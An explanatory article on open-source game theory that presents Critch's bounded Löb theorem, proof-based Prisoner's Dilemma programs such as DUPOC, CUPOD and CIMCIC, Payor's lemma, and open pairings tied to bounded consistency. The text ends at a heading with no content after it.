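# Critch's bounded Löb theorem and cooperation between programs that read each other's code

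## What changes in a Prisoner's Dilemma when each program can read the other's code?

Open-source game theory is the study of games between programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other), although both would be better off if neither did. In 2016 Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proved that two programs can cooperate in a single round of this game, without a contract, if each one searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Later work, mainly *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), applied the method to other program designs, some of which defect where most people expect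 cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves again that two copies of Critch's program cooperate, using a weaker assumption about the proof system.

In the ordinary game, each player chooses C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's choice. Critch's 2016 paper uses the payoffs below, with the row player's number first.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
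|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Play D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 3 and cooperating scores 2. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting is one point better either way, so game theorists call it dominant. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating. Because there is only one round, neither can threaten to punish the other later.

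Anatol Rapoport held in the 1960s that two rational players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they will reason alike and reach the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality" and thought it was enough to know that the other player had similar ability, a view that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes as controversial. When the players are programs that can read each other's code, nobody has to guess how alike they are. The LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation, version 2* describes a game of this kind. Two people each write a program that receives the other program's source code as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect), and the two outputs count as moves in a normal Prisoner's Dilemma.

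### The program that cooperates only with its copy

There are now two games, one between the programs and one between their designers. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for the designers' game. It is a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that compares the opponent's source code with its own, character by character, and cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. (A program can contain a description of its own text through a technique called quining.) Two identical copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one designer submits a different program, hoping to earn 3, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the new program earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither designer gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.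 Mutual defection, the only equilibrium when the programs can't read each other's code, is still an equilibrium here because no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects.

The idea predates its name. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) traces the exact-copy program to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988; Howard wrote it in BASIC. Tennenholtz went further and proved a "folk theorem", which shows that programs that compare texts can support any feasible payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

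However, this cooperation requires the two programs' texts to match exactly. If one designer adds a comment such as "version 2", which the computer ignores when it runs the code, each program finds a mismatch and both defect. The designers get 1 each, even though they wanted the same thing and wrote the same logic. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls such equilibria "extremely fragile" because two communities that write the program slightly differently will defect on each other. A designer could add a list of acceptable texts, but would then have to anticipate every partner worth cooperating with, and the program still could not work out anything about an opponent whose text is not on the list.

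### A program that looks for a proof

Critch's program tests what the opponent will do. Its name is DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it fits in a few lines:

```
DUPOC(k), reading the opponent's source code:
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a valid proof that the opponent
           returns C when it plays DUPOC(k):
            return C
    return D
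```

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. The axioms here can be those of Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. This theory applies to software because logicians can encode any source code, and any run of it, as a number. "This program returns C on that input" then becomes a statement about numbers, which Peano Arithmetic may be able to prove. Critch and colleagues stress that the two players can even be written in different programming languages, since such proofs concern what a program computes.

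The number k is the proof budget, the maximum length in characters of the proofs the program searches through. The search tries strings in alphabetical order, which is extremely slow but always ends. If it ends without finding a proof, DUPOC returns D.

An opponent usually called CooperateBot ignores its input and always returns C. With a budget of 10 characters, DUPOC defects against it, because no proof about a program fits in 10 characters, and CooperateBot gets 0. With a large budget, DUPOC finds the short proof that a program whose only instruction is "return C" returns C, and both sides earn 2. Critch and colleagues reckon that a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, is ample under any reasonable notation to prove the equally simple fact that an unconditional defector defects. They think a hardworking undergraduate could write that proof by hand.

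However large its search budget, DUPOC defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. "DefectBot returns C" is false, so a trustworthy proof system contains no proof of it. DUPOC defects whenever its search finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so it does not need to prove that DefectBot will defect. Both programs earn 1.

A proof system is "trustworthy" here if it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. DUPOC returns C only after its search finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. So DUPOC never cooperates while its opponent defects, whatever the opponent and whatever the budget. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

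The guarantee depends on the proof system being sound. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "DefectBot returns C", so a DUPOC built on one would, with enough budget, cooperate with DefectBot and give it 3 points. Few mathematicians worry that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, but its soundness is still an assumption. The system cannot prove its own soundness, which matters again below.

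### The outcome that is missing

Because DUPOC is unexploitable, an opponent can't collect 3 by defecting while DUPOC cooperates. The opponent gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates but DUPOC finds no proof that it will. The best reply to DUPOC is therefore a program that cooperates and whose code is plain enough for a proof of its cooperation to fit the budget.

Critch's 2016 paper draws a consequence for causal decision theory, the view that an agent should rank its actions by what they bring about and hold fixed whatever they cannot influence. Critch argues that an opponent cannot defect while DUPOC cooperates, because both moves depend on the opponent's source code. If that code prints D, no proof that it prints C exists, so DUPOC does not cooperate. Causal reasoning still counts this outcome as possible, because the printed answer has no effect on DUPOC, which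 reads only the source code and may already have finished. An opponent about to print its answer would therefore treat DUPOC's move as settled and conclude, as in the ordinary game, that D scores one point more whichever move it is.

This need not be a problem for a causal decision theorist who is *writing* the program. The choice of source code causes DUPOC's move, so a theorist reasoning causally at that stage would choose code that provably cooperates. The problem arises only when the reasoning starts after the code is fixed and treats the other player's move as a constant.

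### DUPOC against itself

If no program can earn more than 2 against DUPOC, then two DUPOCs that cooperated with each other would form a program equilibrium. It would be more robust than the equilibrium between two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The next question is whether two DUPOCs do cooperate.

Each copy returns C only if it finds a proof that the other returns C. A proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that one program finds a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on without end. No endless proof fits into k characters, so both searches should fail, both programs should return D, and each designer should get 1.

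Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty across several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect, most often because of the regress. In fact, two DUPOCs cooperate when k is large enough, so nearly all of these people were wrong, even though they work with recursion and proof. This was not a controlled survey, and the answers were not independent because people had discussed the question first.

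The regress argument is right about programs that run the opponent's code to see what it does. Two such programs facing each other fall into an endless loop, each running the other running the first, and Barasz and colleagues reject simple simulation for that reason. DUPOC instead searches for a proof about its opponent. Such a proof can use general facts about the opponent's code without retracing its steps, much as one can show that a sum of even numbers is even without adding them up. The regress argument rules out a proof that unrolls the whole exchange, but another kind of proof may exist.

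DUPOC is deterministic and always halts, so for any given k it returns one answer, and something must determine which. This is easy to miss because cooperation and defection can both seem consistent: a proof might exist and explain why the programs cooperate, or the lack of a proof might explain why they defect.

### Löb's theorem and the idealised agents

What settles it, at least for an idealised version of the program, is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for the statement "p has a proof in the system S", and S ⊢ p for the fact that S proves p. For any system S that includes Peano Arithmetic:

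> If S ⊢ (□p → p), then S ⊢ p.

In words, if a system proves "if p is provable, then p", it proves p.

Anyone who trusts a formal system S to be sound believes "if S proves p, then p" for every sentence p. By Löb's theorem, S can prove such a statement only when it already proves p. For example, let p be "0 = 1". Proving "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that S is consistent, so if S proves this, it also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

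Barasz and colleagues applied Löb's theorem to an agent they named FairBot, which is DUPOC with no limit on proof length. FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By definition, FairBot cooperates with itself if p is provable, so Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of p, so both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had shown it in an unpublished draft.

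The argument does not need identical programs. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The definitions give two implications:

> □A → B and □B → A.

A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) implies □A ∧ □B, which in turn implies A ∧ B. This is the premise of Löb's theorem with "A and B" in place of p, so both agents cooperate. The argument doesn't depend on the programs having identical text, so adding a comment to one doesn't prevent cooperation. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two agents can differ in programming language and, within limits, even in formal system.

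The same argument does not prove mutual defection, because FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation. A proof that it defects would not directly make it defect. One would also have to add that no proof of cooperation exists, which amounts to assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

FairBot cannot be run as software, however, because no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists. Against DefectBot, an unlimited search would run forever and never return D. Barasz and colleagues defined their agents as formulas of arithmetic, and LaVictoire and colleagues let theirs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about provability. In 2014 both groups said that everything carried over to limited searches, arguing that bounded variants of Löb's theorem were well known to logicians. Critch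 disputed this in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, where he complained that the agents "are not actually algorithms" and showed where the short argument fails.

Give FairBot a limit of k characters, so that it becomes DUPOC(k), and write □ₖp for "p has a proof of length at most k". The code now guarantees only

> □ₖp → p,

while Löb's theorem asks for □p → p. The gap is the case in which p has a proof but the shortest one is longer than k. DUPOC(k) would miss that proof and defect, and p would be false although provable. Soundness excludes this, but the system cannot appeal to its own soundness, as Löb's theorem itself shows. Raising the limit does not help. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* uses a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ characters, and the step fails there just as it does for a small one.

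The 2014 results therefore did not cover real programs. Critch later covered an important part of the family of agents that the two papers describe. His bounded version of Löb's theorem, which starts from the weaker premise, applies to DUPOC against itself and against any opponent that is "G-fair", meaning roughly that the opponent is guaranteed to cooperate whenever a short enough proof of DUPOC's cooperation exists. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still found it unclear whether existing logic was adequate for the rest of the family, which includes PrudentBot, an agent that cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

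## How can a program with a limited proof search prove that both will cooperate?

Critch (2016) got around the gap between proofs of limited and unlimited length by treating all budgets at once. He replaced the single sentence p with a formula p(k), which makes one claim for each number k, and he let the length limit depend on k through a function f. The bounded Löb theorem is then:

> Let n = f(k), where f is an increasing computable function that grows fast enough.
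> If S ⊢ "for every k, □ₙp(k) → p(k)", then there is a threshold K such that S ⊢ "for every k > K, p(k)".

For DUPOC the limit is the budget itself, so f(k) = k.

How fast f must grow depends on how many characters the system needs to check a proof. If that number is proportional to the proof's length, f must outgrow every constant multiple of log k (base 2), meaning that for any constant c, f(k) exceeds c·log k once k is large enough. The functions k, k/2 and (log k)² grow fast enough, but 100·log k does not.

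Critch and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a looser definition, requiring only that f(k) exceed *some* positive multiple of log k. Taken literally, this would allow f(k) = ½·log k, and the theorem would be false. A proof of p(k) has to contain the number k, which takes about log k characters, so no proof would fit within the limit. The premise would then hold trivially for every formula, including false ones. The error doesn't affect their results, because they only use limits such as k and k/2.

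### Why the budget is a variable

DUPOC(k) needs a proof that fits within k characters. If each value of k required a new proof, the proofs might grow as fast as k and never fit.

A single proof that treats k as a variable covers every budget. The proof has a fixed length N, and applying it to a particular budget takes a few more lines, which substitute the number for k. Those lines add about log k characters, because k has about log k binary digits (10¹² has only 40). The total length is therefore about N plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k when k is large enough, however large N is.

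### The proof

Let f(k) = k, and call a proof "short" if it has at most s = (log k)² characters. Other choices of s would work, as long as s grows faster than every multiple of log k and stays far below k.

The argument starts from a sentence about its own provability:

> S ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)).

ψ(k) means "if this sentence has a short proof, then p(k)". Logicians build such sentences with the diagonal lemma, which lets a formula refer to itself, much as quining lets a program refer to its own code. Critch proved a version of the lemma for formulas with a parameter k.

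Now suppose that ψ(k) has a short proof. A few more lines unpack its definition and give a proof of "□ₛψ(k) → p(k)". One can also write out a check of the short proof, line by line, and this check is itself a proof of "□ₛψ(k)". Put together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). Its length is s for the original proof, a constant times s for the check, and a multiple of log k for the joining lines. For large k that is less than k characters, so the system proves

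> □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k).

The premise of the theorem is □ₖp(k) → p(k). Chaining the two implications gives

> □ₛψ(k) → p(k),

which is exactly what ψ(k) means. The system has now proved ψ(k) for every large k, and it no longer needs the supposition that a short proof exists.

This last proof is general and has a fixed length, so applying it to a given k takes a fixed number of characters plus a multiple of log k. For large k that is less than (log k)². So ψ(k) has a short proof, and the system can verify this. Since the system has already proved that p(k) holds if ψ(k) has a short proof, it proves p(k).

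Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) returns C when it plays DUPOC(k)". DUPOC's code guarantees the premise, □ₖp(k) → p(k). The theorem then implies that p(k) has a proof for every k above the threshold. For large k, this proof fits within the budget, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The argument uses no other fact about DUPOC, so the regress that misled Critch's audiences never starts.

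### Opponents with different code and different budgets

Critch also proved a theorem about programs that are not copies of each other. A program with parameter k is G-fair if the system proves, for every k and every opponent, that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof of the opponent's cooperation with at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. The theorem is that if two programs are both G-fair and G grows fast enough, they cooperate with each other whenever both their parameters exceed some threshold. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with the proof's length, G grows fast enough when it outgrows every constant multiple of ℓ.

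G-fairness is a condition on behaviour, so it does not matter how a program decides to cooperate. CooperateBot is G-fair because it cooperates whether or not there is a proof that its opponent will. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove.

The two budgets can also differ, which is why the limit includes the extra allowance G(ℓ). Suppose one program has a budget of a million characters, and the other's budget is a number with ten million binary digits. A proof about the second program has to include that number, so it cannot fit into a million characters. But the second program's code also contains the number, which makes ℓ large and raises the first program's limit. Plain DUPOC, which lacks the allowance, can still handle unequal budgets as long as the smaller one is well above the number of digits in the larger.

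The two programs must share a proof system. Every □ in the argument refers to proofs in the same S, and if the programs accepted proofs from different systems, the implications would no longer chain together. The LessWrong post *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes this as a serious practical weakness. Someone confident that two systems are both sound should not much care which one a program uses, but when cooperation is based on Löb's theorem, the choice can determine whether the programs cooperate.

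The theorem also shows only that a threshold for "large enough" exists, without computing it. Critch and colleagues ask what the mirror image of DUPOC does against itself with a budget of 10¹², but their theorem settles this only "for k large", and they do not show that 10¹² is large enough.

### What the proof assumes about checking proofs

Critch and colleagues assume four things about the proof system. It can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k characters, and use abbreviations inside proofs. The fourth assumption is that, for some constant e, whenever there is a proof of k characters, another proof of at most e·k characters verifies that the first is valid.

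The checking cost matters at the step from a short proof of ψ(k) to a proof *that* a short proof exists. Critch and colleagues defend assuming a linear cost by noting that realistic systems can check proofs in linear time. That makes the assumption plausible, but the theorem needs the check to appear as a proof inside the system, which for Peano Arithmetic means a derivation about numbers. By their account, the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, allows the cost to be any increasing computable function. A higher cost then requires a faster-growing f.

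In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* replaced the assumption with a theorem. Its proof system is Peano Arithmetic with two added constants for the actions C and D, and it measures proof length in symbols. If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. The abbreviations were unnecessary, and the other two properties hold for this system.

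A bound of degree 16 is much weaker than a linear one, but it is enough because the argument only checks short proofs. If a short proof has (log k)² symbols, checking it takes at most about (log k)³², and k eventually overtakes any fixed power of log k. With these choices, and ignoring all constants, k pulls ahead only beyond 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. This figure is not an estimate of the true threshold, because the constants would raise it and checking may take far less than the upper bound. But it shows that knowing a threshold exists is very little help to a programmer choosing a budget.

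The same work contains a proof of the bounded Löb theorem, and of DUPOC's cooperation with itself, in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of which prove the bound on checking. The researchers first proved the two results assuming this bound and then proved the bound itself, so DUPOC's cooperation with itself no longer depends on an unproved assumption about checking. They designed the definitions and statements themselves, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. To trust the results, a reader has to examine ten definitions and otherwise rely on Lean and an existing library of formal logic.

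### The search for a more transparent proof

Few people who follow the proof feel they know why the programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to ψ(k), which is abstract and hard to connect with anything the programs do. Their Open Problem 1 asks for a proof of the ordinary Löb theorem without it. They conjecture that the whole proof could refer to itself, along these lines: this text is a proof of C; therefore C is provable; by assumption, if C is provable, then C; therefore C. The first step is the hard part, because the claim that the text is a valid proof itself needs a derivation.

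Critch explained the motive in a November 2022 post, *Open technical problem*. People rarely meet a sentence that refers to itself, but they constantly read and understand documents that do, such as contracts containing the phrase "this agreement". Critch and colleagues sketch such a document for two institutions, which they call a cooperative affidavit. Each institution has already adopted a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and each has inspected the other's policies. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate and citing the inspection records as evidence. The statement adds no means of enforcement, so it isn't a contract, but its prediction is self-fulfilling if the policies are as described.

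Löb's theorem can be used to construct a self-referring proof of this kind, but the post rules this out because the resulting proof of Löb's theorem would be circular. Critch guessed that the problem would take him about three months, as long as the journal paper had. The 2026 formalization settles some other problems from the same list but not this one, and its proof of the bounded theorem also uses the diagonal lemma.

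### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch published a different way around ψ(k), based on a lemma by James Payor. It changes the condition on which the programs cooperate. The post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, states the lemma for proofs of unlimited length:

> If S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to mean "everyone in the group cooperates". The condition is then that everyone cooperates if the group can prove that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring about cooperation.

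The proof uses two standard rules. Necessitation lets one pass from a proof of a statement to a proof that the statement is provable. Distributivity means that if "a implies b" is provable and a is provable, then so is b. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* needs six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
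3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch applied the lemma to three agents, each of which may use its own extension of Peano Arithmetic. He said the argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

The comparison of line counts is fair, but Payor's lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem. Line 4 is already the premise of Löb's theorem, so any statement that satisfies Payor's condition also satisfies Löb's. DUPOC's code supplies only a bounded form of line 4, not the stronger implication in line 3. Payor's lemma therefore does not show that DUPOC cooperates with itself, and it does not solve Open Problem 1. It does offer another program design whose cooperation is easier to prove. Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation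 without Löb* (2023), presents five such designs, but in a later note he concedes that they may be closer to plain uses of Löb's theorem than he had thought.

The lemma does have a technical advantage. Its proof never uses the principle that if x is provable, then the system can prove that x is provable, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out. The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs this principle, whose bounded form took 96,000 lines of Lean.

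More recent interest has focused on agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that Löb's theorem has no sensible counterpart for them. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if x is provable, then x" only when it can prove x. But a person can be nearly certain that their opinion about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. The post finds Payor's lemma more promising but gives no decision procedure for agents that reason with probabilities. LessWrong's topic page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version as a possibility.

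A version for limited proofs exists only in outline. Critch gave a rough form when asked about it in the comments on the 2023 post. In this form, the assumption mixes short and long proofs, and the conclusion has a medium-length proof. He said he had not worked out the lengths precisely.

The limits matter because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. If a program could prove that no proof of cooperation exists, it would also prove "if cooperation is provable, then everyone cooperates", and it would cooperate even with DefectBot. This cannot happen with proofs of unlimited length, because a consistent system never proves that something is unprovable. But a limited system can prove that a statement has no proof below a given length, if only by checking every string up to that length. A program that searched far beyond the length named in its own condition could therefore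 be exploited.

One commenter proposed a program that avoids this by trying longer and longer proofs. When it searches for proofs up to length i, its condition refers to proofs slightly longer than i. If the search succeeds, there is a proof within that longer limit that the program cooperates, so the first half of the implication is true and the opponent cooperates. The commenter claimed that two such programs cooperate when both have large enough budgets, but gave no proof.

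## Which designs cooperate, which defect, and which pairings were left open?

The bounded Löb theorem applies to any statement that becomes true once a program finds a short enough proof of it, so it can apply to "both programs defect" as well as "both programs cooperate". Critch and colleagues compared DUPOC with three other designs, each of which looks for a proof, at most k characters long, of one claim about its opponent and plays a default move if it finds none.

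| Program | Claim it tries to prove | Move if it finds a proof | Default move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | The opponent cooperates | C | D |
| CUPOD | The opponent defects | D | C |
| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | C | D |
| DIMCID | If I cooperate, the opponent defects | D | C |

CUPOD stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", CIMCIC for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", and DIMCID for "defect if my cooperation implies defection".

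The next table gives the outcomes when both programs have the same large budget k. Each entry lists the row program's move first. The table combines the results of Critch and colleagues with those of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, which corrects one outcome and settles two that were open.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
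| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | open | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | open | C, C | D, D |
| **DIMCID** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

### Why two CUPODs defect

CUPOD defects only after finding a proof that its opponent defects, so if the proof system is sound, it never defects against a cooperator. DUPOC has the opposite guarantee, that it never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect CUPODs to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOCs.

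For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other. Let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) returns D when it plays CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds it and returns D, so the code guarantees □ₖp(k) → p(k). This is the premise of the bounded Löb theorem, which implies that p(k) does have such a proof when k is large, so both copies find it and return D.

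Two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two DUPOCs cooperate, with D in place of C. Each program's search finds a proof that the other defects, so the outcome depends on how the programs respond to a proof, and CUPOD's default of cooperating is never used.

### Programs that test an "if"

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC only has to prove that the opponent cooperates *if* CIMCIC does. CIMCIC is still unexploitable, because whenever it cooperates, it has proved this conditional and met its condition, so if the proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates too.

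Two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A CIMCIC and a DUPOC also cooperate for large k. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that both programs cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of CIMCIC's conditional, since "if a, then b" follows from b. When k is large, the longer proof still fits within k characters, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. The bounded Löb theorem then applies with f(k) = k/2.

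Critch and colleagues presented DIMCID as a way to pre-empt exploitation, by defecting against an opponent that would answer cooperation with defection. In Example 5.3(a), which they labelled easy, they asked what DIMCID does against CooperateBot and answered that both cooperate. This looks obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves this answer wrong. For every opponent, including CooperateBot, DIMCID defects once its budget is large enough.

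The mistake is easy to make because "if" has a peculiar meaning in logic. "If DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is equivalent to "DIMCID defects or the opponent defects", so it is true whenever DIMCID defects. Suppose there is a proof, somewhat shorter than k characters, that DIMCID defects. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the "if" statement. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So "DIMCID defects" is true if it has a short enough proof, and by the bounded Löb theorem it is provable for large k, whatever the opponent does.

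CIMCIC avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also yield a proof of its conditional, and CIMCIC would then cooperate. The first proof's conclusion would be false, so a sound system contains no such proof.

The correction also answers Open Problem 6, the outcome of DUPOC against DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so a sound system cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, and DUPOC defects too. Besides guarding against exploitation, DIMCID exploits CooperateBot, scoring 3 while CooperateBot scores 0.

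### DUPOC against CUPOD

For Open Problem 3, Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates. A tempting argument for this is that exchanging C and D throughout DUPOC's code gives CUPOD, so by symmetry the two programs should make opposite moves. DUPOC would then have to be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector.

They saw that the argument has a gap. Exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. They had assumed only that the proof system extends Peano Arithmetic and meets a few efficiency conditions, so it could represent C as 0 and D as 1. A statement about C might then have a proof of exactly k characters, while the shortest proof of the mirrored statement about D is slightly longer. One program's search could succeed and the other's fail, which would produce mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

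*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles the open question for a proof system designed to treat the letters for the two actions alike. Its language has one constant for each action, and an axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. The same axiom with the two constants swapped is also an axiom.

Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in this system produces a proof with the same number of symbols. This is because the axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't contain the constants, the action axiom becomes its mirrored copy, and the rules of logic apply to both constants in the same way.

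Sentences refer to programs by number, and swapping the action constants would leave an ordinary numeral unchanged. The researchers therefore constructed program names that contain these constants, so that the swap turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD returns C against DUPOC". Swapping the two programs' names and swapping C with D turns this into "DUPOC returns D against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove. With equal budgets, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which soundness rules out. So both fail and each program makes its default move: DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This result holds for every k because the argument does not use the bounded Löb theorem. However, the argument does not cover every proof system that meets Critch and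 colleagues' assumptions.

With the payoffs used earlier, DUPOC gets 3 here by exploiting CUPOD, which cooperates by default and gets 0. A designer would therefore do better with DUPOC against either program. Against a CUPOD, it scores 3 where another CUPOD would score 1, and against another DUPOC, it scores 2 through mutual cooperation where a CUPOD would score 0.

### Proving that a search fails

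The common difficulty in the pairings that remain open is that one program cooperates or defects only because its search fails, and the other program has to prove this.

A simple example is CupodTrollBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC. But DUPOC will cooperate only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

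It is easy to prove that two texts differ, but harder to prove that the system contains no short proof that they are the same. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the system has to show that it has no contradiction of length about k. By Gödel's second theorem, it cannot show this for all k at once, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. This rules out a single proof of fixed length that covers every budget, which the bounded Löb theorem relies on.

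For any particular k, the system can prove the claim by checking every possible proof of up to k symbols. However, the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, as Freund and Pakhomov point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). A cleverer proof may be much shorter, but it may still not fit within k symbols.

No general rule can guarantee that a failed search for a proof of at most k symbols has a proof of its failure within the same limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives a counterexample with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Any such proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so its conclusion would be false. In a sound system, the search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, but there is no proof of at most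 k symbols that it does.

### The bounded consistency problem

Con(n) is the statement that no proof of length at most n in a given formal system ends in a contradiction. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that, for some ε > 0, any proof of Con(n) in that same system has at least n^ε symbols, and asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that they do. For a proof system with a particular rule for naming objects, the lower bound rises to roughly n/(log n)².

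The games raise the finer question of whether *about n symbols* are enough, which is the bounded consistency problem. The known results do not answer it, because the lower bounds are below n and the polynomial upper bound can be far above n.

This bears directly on CupodTrollBot. A contradiction somewhat shorter than k symbols could be extended in a few lines to a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD. Proving that no such proof exists therefore also proves that there is no contradiction of that length. So if DUPOC finds the proof it needs, the system proves Con(n) in about n symbols, for n close to k.

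Showing that every proof of Con(n) needs clearly more than n symbols would therefore settle this pairing and others like it, because the searches would then fail. Showing that about n symbols are enough would not settle them by itself, because the full argument must also fit within k symbols.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* examines all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself, and settles 69 of them. It shows that the other nine depend on searches of this kind. The obstacle arises because the programs have equal budgets. If DUPOC's budget were a high enough power of CupodTrollBot's, DUPOC should be able to find the proof, since Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length.

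### CUPOD against CIMCIC

Open Problem 5, the outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC, is one of the nine. CUPOD never exploits anyone, so it cannot defect while CIMCIC cooperates. That leaves three possibilities for large k:

- If CIMCIC proves its conditional, both programs cooperate.
- If CIMCIC fails but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

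Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the problem to these outcomes. The new result is that neither search can succeed unless the system proves its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols. If it cannot, both searches fail and CIMCIC exploits CUPOD.

Mutual defection looks like the least likely of the three outcomes. It requires a proof of at most k symbols that CIMCIC defects. A few more lines would turn this into a proof of CIMCIC's conditional, and if the longer proof also fitted within k symbols, CIMCIC would cooperate. So the shortest proof that CIMCIC defects would have to be so close to the limit that the extra lines didn't fit.

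### A PrudentBot with a limited budget

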